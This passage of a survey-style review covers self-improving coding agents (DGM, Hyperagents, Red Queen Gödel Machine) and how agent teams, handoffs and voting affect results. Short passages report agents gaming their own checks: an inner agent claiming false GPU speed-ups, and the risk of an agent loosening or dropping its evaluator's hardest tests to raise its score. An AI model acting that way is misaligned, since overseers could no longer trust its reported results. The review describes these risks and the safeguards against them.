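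A larger problem arises when the same tasks are used to select a version and to measure its final score. Zhou and colleagues warn that adaptation to those tasks can then look like general progress. The best evidence comes from Ren, Rong and colleagues, who ran DGM, HGM and ELITE from the same initial agent with the same model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. DGM and HGM guided their search with results on 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a set of longer programming tasks. None of the three used the other two benchmarks until the search was over. The table gives success rates in percent, and its last row shows a variant of ELITE that tests its seven copies on 30 of the Pro tasks and keeps the highest scorer.

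| Agent | SWE-bench Pro | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial agent | 60.0 | 64.0 | 64.0 |
| DGM | 86.7 | 63.3 | 62.7 |
| HGM | 88.3 | 65.3 | 64.7 |
| ELITE | 85.6 | 73.3 | 69.3 |
| ELITE, keeping the best-scoring copy | 91.7 | 70.0 | 62.0 |

DGM and HGM gained more than 26 points on the tasks that guided them and almost nothing elsewhere. The variant in the last row shows a similar pattern, with the highest score on Pro but a lower score than the initial agent on Polyglot. It ran only once, while the other self-improving agents' results are averages of three runs. The Verified and Polyglot samples have 50 tasks each, so a two-point difference is a single task.

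Gains seemed to carry over better in DGM's original experiments. The version that evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the initial agent's 14.2%. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet replaced the model it had evolved with, it solved 59.5% of SWE-bench tasks, compared with 19.0% for the initial agent. This may be because the 2025 models depended more on a good editing tool, so fixing it helped across benchmarks and models. Newer models can work with a crude one, so there are fewer general gains to find.

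ELITE's results also depend on how much computation each system uses in its search. DGM used 810 trial runs on tasks and about 43 hours, HGM used 800 and about 16 hours, and ELITE used none and about five hours. Ren, Rong and colleagues state that they did not match the total computation. ELITE's results also depend heavily on its fixed checks. Without them, its average on Pro was 59.4%, slightly below the initial agent, because nothing stopped it from keeping broken versions.

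AIDE² tries to address both task reuse and computing cost. The agents could see one set of scores, but a second, hidden set determined which versions were kept, and every evaluation had the same computing budget. This design is better than selecting and reporting on the same visible tasks, and it was needed because the initial inner agent had reported many false speed-ups in GPU code. Weco claims only that automated improvement had become more cost-effective than its engineers' work. According to 卡皮巴拉在硅谷, when Weco tested the improved agent as the outer agent, it progressed faster but its final score was no higher.

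Weak initial agents inflate the gains even when the testing is fair. In the ELITE run that its developers analysed most closely, the first accepted update raised the score on Pro from 60.0% to 81.7%, and later updates added five points in total. To test a stronger start, they also applied ELITE to the established mini-SWE-agent, with Claude Opus 5.5 as the model. Success rose from 71.7% to 83.3% on Pro, from 70.0% to 78.0% on Verified, and from 72.0% to 78.0% on Polyglot. This removed about 41% of the failures on Pro, compared with 64% for the weaker initial agent with DeepSeek. This was a single run, and the gains on Verified and Polyglot amount to only four and three tasks, but it suggests that self-editing can still improve an agent that starts with a strong model and a decent scaffold.

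Changing the model can improve an agent more than any of these edits. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, DGM's two-tool agent solved 64.0% of the Verified sample before it had changed any of its code. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it solved 50.0% after two weeks of self-editing. The comparison is rough because the two figures come from different samples of tasks.

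## Whether the improvement procedure must also be open to change

The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) could rewrite its own code, but not the step that planned each rewrite. In that step, a language model read the agent's code and the record of one failed task, then proposed one plan to improve the agent. The model's prompt gave "better or new tools usable across any repository" as its example of a general improvement, which may partly explain why DGM put so much work into its editor.

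Jenny Zhang, who had also worked on DGM, then made this step editable too, with colleagues at Meta and several universities. In *Hyperagents*, released in March 2026 and revised in November, they argue that a system can keep improving only if it can also change how it improves.

### The regress argument

A meta agent with a fixed design can improve a task agent only within the limits of that design. Developers could add a second meta agent to improve the first, but then the second one's design would set the limit, and a third would have the same problem. *Hyperagents* proposes avoiding this regress by making the meta agent part of the program it edits. A hyperagent is a single program containing a task agent and a meta agent that can rewrite both the task agent and itself.

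DGM partly improved its own improvement procedure, since getting better at programming also made it better at editing itself. This works only when the tasks and the self-editing need similar skills. Getting better at writing poetry, for example, does not make an agent better at rewriting its own code.

The meta agent in Meta Agent Search never changed, but it could in principle write any task agent that Python can express, so "confined" may be too strong a word. Making the meta agent editable would not add to the task agents it could write, though it may change which ones the system finds in the time it has. Lu similarly distinguishes finding acceptable solutions more often from becoming able to solve tasks that the system previously could not, and notes that a higher score does not show which has happened.

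Self-reference also doesn't remove every fixed level. *Hyperagents* concedes that every real system has a fixed boundary, such as its hardware or objective, and claims only to move that boundary outward. The regress argument therefore can't show that any particular fixed meta agent is holding a system back. Whether it is depends on how good the meta agent is, which has to be tested by experiment.

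### How a hyperagent edits itself

The system in the experiments is called DGM-Hyperagents, or DGM-H. It starts with an archive containing one simple hyperagent, then repeats four steps.

First, it draws a parent from the archive at random, with a probability proportional to

weight = 1 / (1 + e^(−10 × (score − m))) × 1 / (1 + c)

where m is the average of the three highest scores in the archive, and c is the number of working children the version already has. As in DGM, the rule favours high scores (the first factor) and few working children (the second). For an archive of three versions, the calculation might look like this:

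| Version | Score | Working children | Weight | Chance of being drawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 7 | 0.091 | 20% |
| B | 0.60 | 4 | 0.100 | 22% |
| C | 0.50 | 0 | 0.269 | 58% |

The lowest scorer is the likeliest parent because nobody knows yet what its children would be like.

Next, the parent's meta agent edits a copy of the whole program. It is given the locations of the code and earlier results, and the number of rounds left. Its initial instruction is a single line, to modify any part of the code. It may change prompts, tools, memory, control flow, and the number and arrangement of model calls, in the task agent or in itself.

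The system then tests the new task agent on a few tasks and, if it does well enough, on the rest. If the program runs, the system stores the new version with its score. If the system later draws this version as a parent, the version's revised meta agent will do the editing.

No step scores the meta agent directly. A better meta agent becomes more common in the archive only because the task agents it writes tend to score higher, so useful changes to the improvement procedure may take several rounds to raise scores.

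### What an editable meta agent gained

The main experiment combined two kinds of task in one run. In paper review, the agent read a machine-learning paper and predicted whether a conference had accepted it. In robot reward design, it wrote a reward function, the formula that scores a simulated four-legged robot's behavior during training. During the search, the agent wrote reward functions for walking forward, but in the final test it had to write one for getting the robot's torso as high as possible.

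The researchers ran each method five times for 100 rounds, using Claude Sonnet 4.5 to edit the code. The table gives median scores on tasks not used in the search, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. In the customised DGM, people had rewritten the fixed instruction step to suit these tasks.

| Method | Paper review | Robot reward design |
|---|---|---|
| Initial agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| DGM-H | 0.710 (0.590–0.750) | 0.372 (0.355–0.436) |
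| DGM-H, meta agent held fixed | 0.0 (0.0–0.130) | 0.213 (0.180–0.348) |
| DGM-H, no archive | 0.0 (0.0–0.560) | 0.116 (0.0–0.348) |
| Original DGM | 0.0 (0.0–0.510) | 0.0 (0.0–0.090) |
| Customised DGM | 0.590 (0.570–0.650) | 0.348 (0.305–0.385) |
| Existing hand-designed solution | 0.630 | 0.348 |

DGM-H did significantly better than the two reduced versions and the original DGM on both kinds of task. On the robot task, its small lead in score over the hand-designed solution reflects a difference in behavior. A robot that stands as tall as it can scores 0.348, whereas the reward functions from DGM-H almost always taught the robot to jump.

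The rise from 0.0 to 0.710 in paper review overstates the gain in reviewing skill. The initial agent scored zero because its answers were in the wrong format, so part of the early progress was learning to use the right one. One later version was right 49% of the time while accepting 99% of papers, so the gain in reviewing skill is closer to a rise from about 0.5 to 0.71.

The version with a fixed meta agent was also a weak baseline. Its median of 0.0 means that in at least three of the five runs, the best agent after 100 rounds got nothing right in paper review. A meta agent whose only instruction is to modify any part of the code is easy to improve on. The scoring put this version at a further disadvantage, because an agent that failed the short first test on either kind of task received zero for the remaining tasks of both kinds.

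The customised DGM is a fairer test of whether a fixed procedure holds a system back. Its median scores were lower than those of DGM-H, but not significantly. This doesn't show that the two are equally good, because with five runs each, the signed-rank test the researchers used can find a significant difference only if the same method scores higher in all five pairs. Still, a fixed procedure that people had designed for the task came close to an editable one. The clearest advantage of DGM-H was that it didn't need people to design a procedure for the task.

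Making the procedure editable brought no clear benefit on programming tasks, even though *Hyperagents* describes DGM's fixed instruction step as a bottleneck. People had written that step for programming tasks, and it already suited them. In 80 rounds with the models that DGM had used, DGM-H rose from 0.084 to 0.267 on the full Polyglot benchmark, while DGM rose from 0.142 to 0.307.

### Testing the improver separately

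Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) argue in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* that comparing a run with an editable meta agent to a run with a fixed one cannot by itself show that the later meta agent is better at making improvements, because the task agents have changed too. They recommend a swap test, in which an earlier and a later meta agent start from the same system, have the same budget, and produce new versions for testing. Of the 114 self-improvement studies they audited, 26 claimed a better improvement procedure, but only four had made this comparison with identical starting points and matched budgets.

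*Hyperagents* includes an experiment that comes close. Its measure, imp@k, gives a meta agent k attempts to produce better task agents and records how much the best one gains:

imp@k = test score of the best new agent − test score of the starting agent

A separate set of validation tasks determines which agent is best. The meta agent stays fixed, so the measure reflects how well it improves task agents, not itself. If the starting agent scores 0.20 and the best of 50 new agents scores 0.45, then imp@50 is the difference, 0.25.

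The researchers gave hyperagents from the paper review and robot reward runs the unfamiliar task of grading solutions to Olympiad-level mathematics problems. From each of the five runs, they chose the version whose descendants had improved the most, giving less weight to more distant descendants. To separate the two parts of a hyperagent, they then removed all the accumulated edits to either the task agent or the meta agent.

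| What came from the earlier run | imp@50 in each of the five runs | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Neither part | 0.00, 0.01, 0.00, 0.00, 0.13 | 0.000 |
| Task agent only | 0.56, 0.10, 0.00, 0.00, 0.19 | 0.100 |
| Meta agent only | 0.66, 0.63, 0.57, 0.55, 0.62 | 0.620 |
| Both parts | 0.63, 0.63, 0.60, 0.54, 0.63 | 0.630 |

The evolved meta agent accounts for nearly all of the benefit. The lowest of its five results is more than four times the initial meta agent's highest, although both started from the same task agent. Agents transferred from the customised DGM runs to the new task had a median imp@50 of 0.0. These results are good evidence that DGM-H had become better at improving agents, and that this skill was not specific to its original tasks.

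However, the budgets matched only in the number of attempts. An evolved meta agent may make more model calls in each attempt, up to a time limit, so some of its advantage could come from extra computation. The starting score was again 0.0 because the answers were wrongly formatted, and an improver that quickly fixes the format gets a large gain from that alone.

A longer run suggests that the evolved meta agent mainly gave the system a head start. After 200 rounds in which the meta agents could keep changing, hyperagents from the earlier runs reached 0.640 in mathematics grading and those that started from scratch reached 0.610, a difference that was not significant. In Lu's terms, this looks more like faster search than a wider range of solvable tasks, although both runs may have been close to the limit of what the model could do.

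The researchers also tried a stronger starting point, combining an evolved meta agent with ProofAutoGrader, an existing human-designed grader. Over 200 rounds, the score on the held-out tasks rose from 0.670 to 0.700. On the full benchmark, accuracy rose from 56.1% to 60.1%, mostly because the new grader better recognised partly correct and almost correct solutions. The improved procedure could therefore improve good human work, but much less than it improved an agent that couldn't format its answers.

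### What the agents changed in their own procedure

The initial meta agent had no routine for learning from earlier attempts. During the runs, meta agents wrote code that read past results before an edit, recorded each version's score, and compared the average of the last five scores with the average of the previous five. They also added a memory to store conclusions for later versions. According to one entry, version 55 was the most accurate paper reviewer but too harsh, version 64 was more balanced but less accurate, and the next edit should combine the two.

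Other changes guarded against mistakes in the meta agent's own work. One was a check for reviewers that give nearly every paper the same verdict. It exposed the version that accepted 99% of papers, and accuracy rose from 49% to 63% after corrections. Another change adjusted the instructions to the number of rounds left. The meta agent was to consider fundamental changes, including to the agent's architecture, when more than five rounds remained, and to make only safe changes when two or fewer remained.

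The researchers credit such features with the gains on unfamiliar tasks. This is plausible, but they base it on reading the code and did not remove the memory or the score tracking to see how much each contributed.

Most of these additions are assets in the formula of Zhou and colleagues, since they give the meta agent more information. Reading past results before each edit also adds a stage to the meta agent's workflow. The task agents changed less than descriptions of them suggest. *Hyperagents* reports that paper review moved to a "multi-stage" process. In the code it prints for the best reviewer, however, both stages are instructions within one prompt to one model call, and a later edit replaced them with a list of criteria. The best robot-reward agent gained documentation of the simulator and a way to retry failed calls. Allowing edits to the improvement procedure thus led to a better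 procedure but not, in these examples, to a new division of labour among agents.

### Letting agents choose the parent

In the main experiments, people still set the rule for choosing parents from the archive. In a smaller experiment reported in the appendix, DGM-H began by choosing parents at random, and the newest version in the archive could rewrite the rule and apply it in the next round.

In all five runs, the agents soon replaced random choice with a version of the upper confidence bound, a standard method that adds a bonus to the scores of options tried only a few times. Some later rules also explored more when progress slowed. The final test scores, averaged over paper review and robot rewards, were 0.428 with random choice, 0.491 with the editable rule, and 0.532 with the rule that people had written. None of the differences was significant.

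The agents could evidently recognise a poor selection rule and find a known remedy, much as GPT-4 had chosen beam search in STOP. But they did not improve on a rule that people had carefully designed, and the researchers suspect that the evolved rules were too complicated and too sensitive to their settings. The setup may also have hindered the agents, because the newest version chose the parents whether or not it was any good. The effect of a selection rule also shows only after many rounds, so an agent has little evidence for judging its own. At this stage, leaving the selection rule fixed seems to do little harm.

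### Why the evaluator stays outside

An agent that could edit its own evaluator would usually find it easier to raise its score by changing the tests, for example by making them more lenient or dropping the hardest ones, than by doing better work. DGM-H therefore cannot change its evaluator or the tasks, which also keeps scores comparable from round to round. An agent can still exploit weaknesses in a test it cannot edit.

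A fixed evaluator can also limit improvement. Chen and colleagues argue in their survey that a self-improvement loop can only be as good as the signal that stands in for human judgement. Progress in DGM-H levelled off within a few hundred rounds, and the DGM-H researchers suggest that the fixed tasks and evaluator may be the reason. They can't separate this effect from the limits of the model, which was also fixed. They also say that their results do not establish self-accelerating improvement.

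*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) lets the evaluator change under supervision. It divides the search into periods. Within each period, one fixed evaluator scores every task agent while the system develops candidate replacements. At the end of the period, the system tests the current evaluator and the candidates on a fixed set of examples with known answers, such as patches that human maintainers accepted or rejected. A candidate replaces the current evaluator only if it does better, and the system then deletes all scores that depended on the old evaluator.

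This limits how far standards can slip. If the estimate of each evaluator's accuracy is within η of the true value, then

accuracy of the new evaluator ≥ accuracy of the old evaluator − 2η

so with estimates that are off by at most two percentage points, a replacement can be at most four points worse. The guarantee covers only accuracy on the fixed examples.

On DeepSWE, a programming benchmark, the best agent from this method passed 82.1% of held-out tasks, compared with 75.0% for a hyperagent system with a fixed evaluator. At equal search cost, the two systems had similar results, but the one with the fixed evaluator then stopped improving. The benchmark's tests scored the agents throughout, and the changing evaluator, an automated code reviewer, provided an additional signal. The result therefore supports adding an evaluator that can improve, but is little evidence about whether a fixed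 one can be removed.

When both the agent and the evaluator change, a higher score can come from better work or a more lenient evaluator. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) recommends rescoring saved versions of the agent with different evaluators to tell which. Suppose an old agent scored 0.60 with the old evaluator, and its successor scores 0.70 with the new one. If the old agent scores 0.68 with the new evaluator, then 0.08 of the apparent 0.10 gain comes from the change of evaluator.

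The regress argument also applies to the evaluator. The evaluator can now change, but each change is judged against a fixed set of answers that someone has to supply. Making the program self-referential solved the problem for the meta agent because an outside test could show whether its edits worked, but an evaluator that judged its own improvement would have no such test.

Some tasks, such as writing scientific papers, have no set of right answers. Iacob and colleagues also had agents write papers, guided by an evolving reviewer that they checked against real conference decisions. A panel of AI judges accepted 40.5% of the resulting papers, up from 21.8%. But that panel is another fixed evaluator, and human scientists may not agree with its decisions.

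## How much roles and communication limit the gain from better agents

A procedure that improves every agent in a team may not change how the team is organised. How much the better agents improve the finished work then depends on how well they pass work to one another.

Suppose that a job has three parts and that a different agent does each. The job succeeds only if all three parts are right and both handoffs preserve what the next agent needs to know. If a is the chance that an agent does its part correctly, h is the chance that a handoff works, and all these events are independent, then

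chance of success = a³ × h²

| Each part right | Poor handoffs (h = 85%) | Good handoffs (h = 98%) | One agent, no handoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 52.7% | 70.0% | 72.9% |
| 95% | 61.9% | 82.3% | 85.7% |
| 100% | 72.3% | 96.0% | 100% |

Better agents help both teams, but they help the team with good handoffs more. Raising *a* from 90% to 95% increases the share of jobs finished by about 9 points with poor handoffs and 12 with good ones. With poor handoffs, even perfect agents would finish only 72% of jobs.

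A team makes sense if specialists do their parts better than a generalist would. If specialists succeed at each part 90% of the time and a generalist 80%, the generalist finishes 51% of jobs, fewer than either team. If a better model brings all of them to 95%, the generalist finishes 86%, more than either team. A team can therefore lose its advantage even as every agent in it improves. Real agents can also catch one another's mistakes, which this calculation leaves out, so experiments have to determine whether a team or a generalist does better.

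### When several agents beat one

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compares a single agent with four kinds of team. In an independent team, the agents work separately and a final step combines their answers without comparing them. A centralised team has a coordinator that hands out the work and checks it. In a decentralised team, the agents debate with one another. A hybrid team has a coordinator, but the other agents also send some messages directly to one another.

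They ran these five arrangements with up to nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks, for a total of 260 combinations. The tools and instructions were the same throughout. The agents in a team shared the same maximum number of steps that a single agent had to itself. The table shows results for five of the benchmarks. The changes are relative, so +80.8% means a rise from 34.9% to 63.1%.

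| Benchmark | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (analysts' tasks) | 34.9% | +80.8% | +57% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 31.8% | +9.2% | −35% |
| WorkBench (office tasks) | 62.9% | +5.6% | −11% |
| SWE-bench Verified (bug repair) | Above 45% for most models | −2% | −15% |
| PlanCraft (planning in Minecraft) | 56.8% | −39.1% | −70.0% |

Financial analysis splits easily into separate questions, but each step in PlanCraft depends on the one before. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, placed six blocks and crafted the wall. A centralised team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory. Only the third agent's work was necessary, because the recipe lookup was instant and every agent could already see the inventory.

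Kim and colleagues conclude that adding agents tends to hurt performance once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks, because the remaining room for improvement is too small to make up for the burden of coordination. The table supports this only roughly, since the decentralised team gained a little on WorkBench, where the single agent was already at 63%. The SWE-bench results also come from only 20 tasks per combination. In their test of MANTA, Huang and colleagues found that a fixed team beat a single agent on PlanCraft by 12 points, though they used a different model and different teams. Splitting a limited number of steps among agents, as Kim and colleagues did, may be especially harmful when the steps have to be done in order.

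The worst results in the table are partly due to the independent team's crude design, which had no way to choose between its agents' answers. Kim and colleagues report that independent agents amplified errors by a factor of 17.2, and centralised teams by 4.4. These factors are estimates, based on token counts, of the extra work that coordination failures caused. Measured by failed tasks, the factor was only about 1.1 to 1.3. Teams that checked the work contained errors better on both measures.

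Stronger models raised the average score under all five arrangements, so a poor arrangement did not generally cancel the gain from better agents, though it still could on a particular task. The best arrangement seems fairly predictable. A statistical model based on measurements such as overhead and redundancy explained only 37% of the variation in scores, but it correctly predicted the best arrangement for 87% of the combinations not used to fit it.

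### What goes wrong between agents

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, a 2025 study by Cemri and colleagues, people read records of agents' work and classified the failures. According to *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), the study covered seven popular systems and more than 200 tasks, and often found minimal gains over a single agent. The readers identified 14 kinds of failure and agreed closely on how to classify them. About 42% of failures came from the system's design, such as an ambiguous role or a missing rule for when to stop. Another 37% arose between agents, such as when they worked from conflicting assumptions or passed on incomplete information. The rest were faults in checking the work or ending it.

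A self-editing agent could fix some of the design faults with a few lines of text or code. But clearer role definitions and different orchestration were not enough on their own in an early version of the study, which *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) summarises. The researchers later released a larger collection, with more than 1,600 annotated records according to *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026). The shares describe the systems of that time, which ran on weaker models.

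More recent work suggests that discussion between agents can itself cause failures. Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) analysed 3,211 failed runs in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*. In these runs, agents exchanged several rounds of messages on subjects from medicine to coding. Problems in correcting errors and reaching a decision explained more failures than isolated mistakes in the first round, and many failures appeared only after the agents had read one another's answers. For example, a majority could persuade a correct agent to change its answer. Improving that agent's first answer does not help if the group discards it. The sample contains only failures, so it can't show how often discussion corrects a wrong answer.

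More communication isn't an easy remedy because its cost grows quickly. If every agent in a group of n can exchange messages with every other, the number of two-way links is

n(n − 1) / 2

which gives 6 links for 4 agents, 28 for 8, and 120 for 16. Four times as many agents need twenty times as many links. A star goes from 3 links to 15, but its coordinator then has to read and summarise everything. Kim and colleagues measured the extra work of coordination relative to a single agent. It was 58% for independent teams, 263% for decentralised ones, 285% for centralised ones and 515% for hybrids.

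*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) finds a similar overhead in teams that build web applications. Token use per agent fell as the first agents joined, reached a minimum at about eight agents, and rose again as coordination came to dominate. These results measure only token use, and the team size that gives the best quality could be larger or smaller.

Restricting how many answers each agent reads is one way to limit the compute a larger team needs. In *Self-Adapting Group of Experts for Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026), each agent reads at most two others' answers per round, so nine agents read at most 18 answers instead of 72. Going from four agents to nine raised average accuracy by only 1.5 points with one small model and 1.8 with another.

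### Who assigns the roles

Dochkina tested what happens when agents choose their own roles. She did more than 20,000 runs on invented business and technical tasks, using eight models and groups of 4 to 256 agents. An AI judge scored each solution from 0.25 to 1. The table shows the four main arrangements, first with 8 agents running on GPT-4.1-mini and then with 16 on Claude Sonnet 4.6.

| Arrangement | How the agents divide the work | 8 agents | 16 agents |
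|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | One agent assigns the roles, and the others work in parallel | 0.640 | 0.767 |
| Sequential | In a fixed order, each agent reads all earlier work, then chooses a role or passes | 0.724 | 0.875 |
| Broadcast | All agents announce the roles they intend to take, then decide | 0.510 | – |
| Shared | All agents choose at once, knowing only the roles from past tasks | 0.503 | – |

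With the same model, the sequential arrangement scored 44% higher than the shared one. It scored 14% higher than the coordinator in the larger test, and about 12% higher with two open models, DeepSeek v3.2 and GLM-5. Dochkina concludes that a fixed order with free choice of roles works better than either full control or full freedom.

Her explanation is that agents in the sequence see finished work, which is more reliable than a coordinator's plan, an announced intention or a record of past tasks. This seems right, but it makes the experiment less of a test of the freedom to choose roles than the title *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* suggests. The coordinator's workers never saw one another's results, whereas the last of 16 agents in the sequence had read the work of the other 15. In a separate test with 8 agents, which compared free and fixed roles more directly, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did 3.5%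 better with free roles and GLM-5 did 9.6% worse. The order of work and the flow of information therefore probably account for more of the 14% than the freedom to choose roles. The change takes little code, because the program only has to call the agents one after another and pass along the earlier outputs.

Dochkina infers from the free-role test that only models above some threshold of ability benefit from organising themselves. But two models are too few to locate such a threshold, and she classes GLM-5, which falls below it here, as a strong model when she compares the sequence with the coordinator. Still, Claude declined to contribute in 8.6% of cases and GLM-5 in only 0.8%, which may mean that Claude was better at judging when it had nothing to add.

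Using a stronger model didn't always improve the team's results either. In a test of 32 agents with fixed roles, GPT-4.1-mini scored 0.971 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 only 0.689. Dochkina suggests that fixed roles hold back strong models. However, Claude did well in tests with different tasks and group sizes, and access limits reduced the number of tasks some models completed.

Increasing the group from 64 agents to 256 did not measurably raise the average score, which stayed at about 0.96, and about 45% of the largest group sat idle. But this test used only the simplest tasks and a single model, and scores that close to 1 leave almost no room for improvement. Dochkina describes cost as growing more slowly than the number of agents, though by her own figure four times as many agents cost 4.6 times as much. Groups that lost an agent recovered their quality within one round. On the hardest tasks,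 where stakeholders had conflicting interests, scores stayed near 0.6.

None of these comparisons includes a single agent with the same number of model calls. An agent that revised its own work 16 times might do as well as the sequence of 16 agents, so the results show which team is better but not whether a team is needed.

### Choosing the best answer, and voting

Agents can also all attempt the same task instead of dividing it, and the system then picks one answer or takes a vote. How well either method works depends on whether the agents fail on the same tasks.

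Take three agents that are each right 70% of the time. If their errors are independent, a majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784

If their errors coincide, the vote adds nothing and the majority is right 70% of the time. Other patterns are possible with the same three agents:

| Pattern of errors | A majority is right | At least one agent is right |
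|---|---|---|
| All three fail on the same tasks | 70% | 70% |
| Errors are independent | 78.4% | 97.3% |
| No two fail on the same task | 100% | 100% |
| Every failure involves exactly two agents | 55% | 100% |

The last column shows the score a perfect checker could achieve by picking a correct answer whenever one exists. This can be much higher than the vote's score, because voting discards correct answers that only a minority gives.

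Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues prove that choosing the best of several answers reaches exactly the best agent's ceiling, because the chosen answer always comes from one of the agents. They had expected that choosing among agents with different abilities could do slightly better, until they found a counterexample while checking the proof by computer. Choosing can still make improvement faster. If one agent is sure to add at least 0.05 to the quality of the work each round and another at least 0.10, choosing the better result each time adds at least 0.10 per round. That closes a gap of 0.60 in at most six rounds, while the slower agent alone might need twelve.

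The theorem's ceiling is the highest quality that an agent can reach on any task, not the agent's average over many tasks. Choosing among several agents' answers can give a higher average than any single agent achieves, as the 97.3% in the table shows, because different agents supply the answers to different tasks. *The View from Nowhere* (2026) reports that the versions of a self-modifying system together solve more tasks than the best version does alone. A group with a reliable checker can therefore score well above its best member on a benchmark.

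Voting needs no checker, but the agents must fail on different tasks. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues show that a simple majority gets every task right if and only if fewer than half of the agents fail on each one. They then counted failures among 30 agents on 55 real bug reports. They made the agents by combining two Claude models, Sonnet and Haiku, with three kinds of feedback and running each combination five times. On 23 of the 55 tasks (42%), at least half of the agents failed, and on at least one task all 30 failed.

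That is higher than the average agent's failure rate of 36%, but the difference comes from mixing a strong model with a weak one. Among the 15 Sonnet agents, a majority failed on 8 tasks, or 14.5%, almost exactly the average Sonnet agent's failure rate. If those agents had failed independently at that rate on every task, a majority would have failed on fewer than one task in a thousand. Instead, they mostly failed on the same tasks, so a majority vote was no more reliable than the average Sonnet agent.

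Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues point out that this was a weak test of diversity, because all the agents came from one company and the different kinds of feedback had no detectable effect. Models from different companies might fail on different tasks. The finding is still relevant to an agent that edits its own code around one fixed model, since adding copies of itself and a vote is one of the easiest ways to change its organisation.

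A more elaborate vote can give each agent its own weight and keep consulting the same pool, concentrating each time on the tasks that still fail. Let ε be the lowest error rate that any weighted vote of the pool can reach, and let γ be how far each consulted agent's success rate exceeds 50% on the tasks, weighted in this way. If ε is above zero, the number of rounds T for which every consulted agent can keep that advantage is limited:

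T ≤ ln(1/ε) / (2γ²)

At least one task in 55 is beyond all 30 agents, so no weighted vote among them can have an error rate below 1/55. An advantage of 10 percentage points can therefore last for at most ln(55) / 0.02, or about 200 rounds. After that, running more rounds with the same pool cannot maintain the advantage, but adding an agent that solves the remaining tasks could.

### Whether dividing the work escapes the result

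The proof about choosing assumes that each answer comes from one agent. When agents build on one another's work, the team can produce something that none of its members could produce alone. For example, if a web shop needs a database and a payment system, and each of two agents can build only one of these, they can complete the shop by dividing the work. Choosing the better of their separate attempts would leave the shop without one of the two parts.

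The result on choosing therefore does not apply to dividing work among roles. Division still changes only the scaffold, so it may raise the present ceiling but not V*(W), the limit set by the fixed model. In the small bug-fixing agent, for example, the reviewer that reads the raw test results may enable the agent to produce patches it could not produce before.

How often this happens is less clear. If the roles are only different instructions to the same model, the agents may share blind spots, and dividing the work will add handoffs without adding ability. Dividing the work is more promising when the agents split information or working space that one agent could not use well all at once.

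The finance results are the best sign that dividing the work among agents can do more than save time. The single agent solved 35% of tasks, compared with 63% for the centralised team, even though it could take as many steps as the whole team. But to show that the team can solve tasks a single agent can't, an experiment would have to give the single agent many more attempts and find that it still failed on tasks the team solved. A single agent might also get the same benefit from a better workflow, such as handling the parts one at a time and clearing its history in between.

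### Improving alone or together

Agents can also share what they learn while they are improving. Chen and colleagues describe SAGE (Pan, Zhu and colleagues, 2026; unrelated to the system of nine small agents), which tests this by comparing agents that improve in isolation with agents that share what they learn, at equal compute.

*From Solo to Social Learning* (2026) addresses the same question and finds that groups of agents that controlled their own sharing built on one another's skills but did no better than independent learners that used the same number of tokens. Studying others uses tokens that an agent could otherwise use for its own attempts.

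Agents may also be poor at learning from one another. In *CATArena* (2025), agents revised their programs between rounds of a tournament and could study their own logs and their rivals' code. Most models improved mainly by examining their own mistakes, and often treated the rivals' code as a distraction. Newer models may make better use of rivals' code.

Sharing experience seems more useful when the improvement procedure organises it. *Group-Evolving Agents* (2026) describes GEA, in which pairs of parents share experience. Its comparison runs the system without sharing for twice as many rounds, so both systems produce about the same number of agents, though not necessarily with the same number of tokens. GEA solved 88% of 60 Polyglot tasks in one run. *MetaShare* (2026), in which three meta agents draw on a common pool of experience, averaged 91.7% over five runs with the same model, or about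 two more tasks than GEA. Using three meta agents roughly tripled the cost of self-modification, but the total cost rose much less because most of the budget went on testing the agents. The main comparison with a single meta agent changes both the sharing and the number of proposals, so it does not isolate the effect of sharing.

*The View from Nowhere* gives the improvement procedure a summary of the whole population's results, edits and failures. If every version fails a task, they probably share a fault. If only some fail, the procedure can compare their records with those of the versions that succeeded. The system produced stronger agents at lower cost than competing systems, which suggests that some of the knowledge in an archive goes unused when each lineage learns only from its own attempts.

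## Whether gains level off while the model stays fixed

An agent with a fixed model can improve only up to some limit, but the theorem that proves this does not show where the limit is. Researchers can look for it by letting an agent keep rewriting its code until it stops improving. However, an agent can also stop improving because it searches badly, the tests are faulty, or only the hardest tasks remain. The model is the likely cause only if changing it helps after changes to everything else have stopped helping.

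### Four rounds of revision

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues counted the failures that 30 Claude agents shared, and the same runs show how gains change with repeated revision. Each agent ran inside mini-SWE-agent, on Sonnet or the weaker Haiku, and had four rounds to fix each of 55 bugs from SWE-bench Lite, a smaller selection of SWE-bench tasks. This made 1,650 runs in all. In later rounds, the agent saw nothing about its previous attempt, the previous patch, or the patch and a list of the tests that still failed. The score was the share of tests that passed, and the table shows how much each revision added, on average, to the best score so far.

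| Model | First revision | Second revision | Third revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku | 0.097 | 0.036 | 0.033 |
| Sonnet | 0.156 | 0.068 | 0.029 |

The gains shrink, as the theorem predicts for an agent whose reachable set stays fixed, but the researchers decline to say that the fixed set is the cause. The agent stopped as soon as a patch passed, so solved tasks counted as zero gain in later rounds, and the unsolved ones were fewer and harder. Among 275 Sonnet runs, the number that could still improve fell from 113 to 49. The gains in the table fell by more than four-fifths, but if they cover the same runs, the gain per unfinished run fell by only a little more than half.

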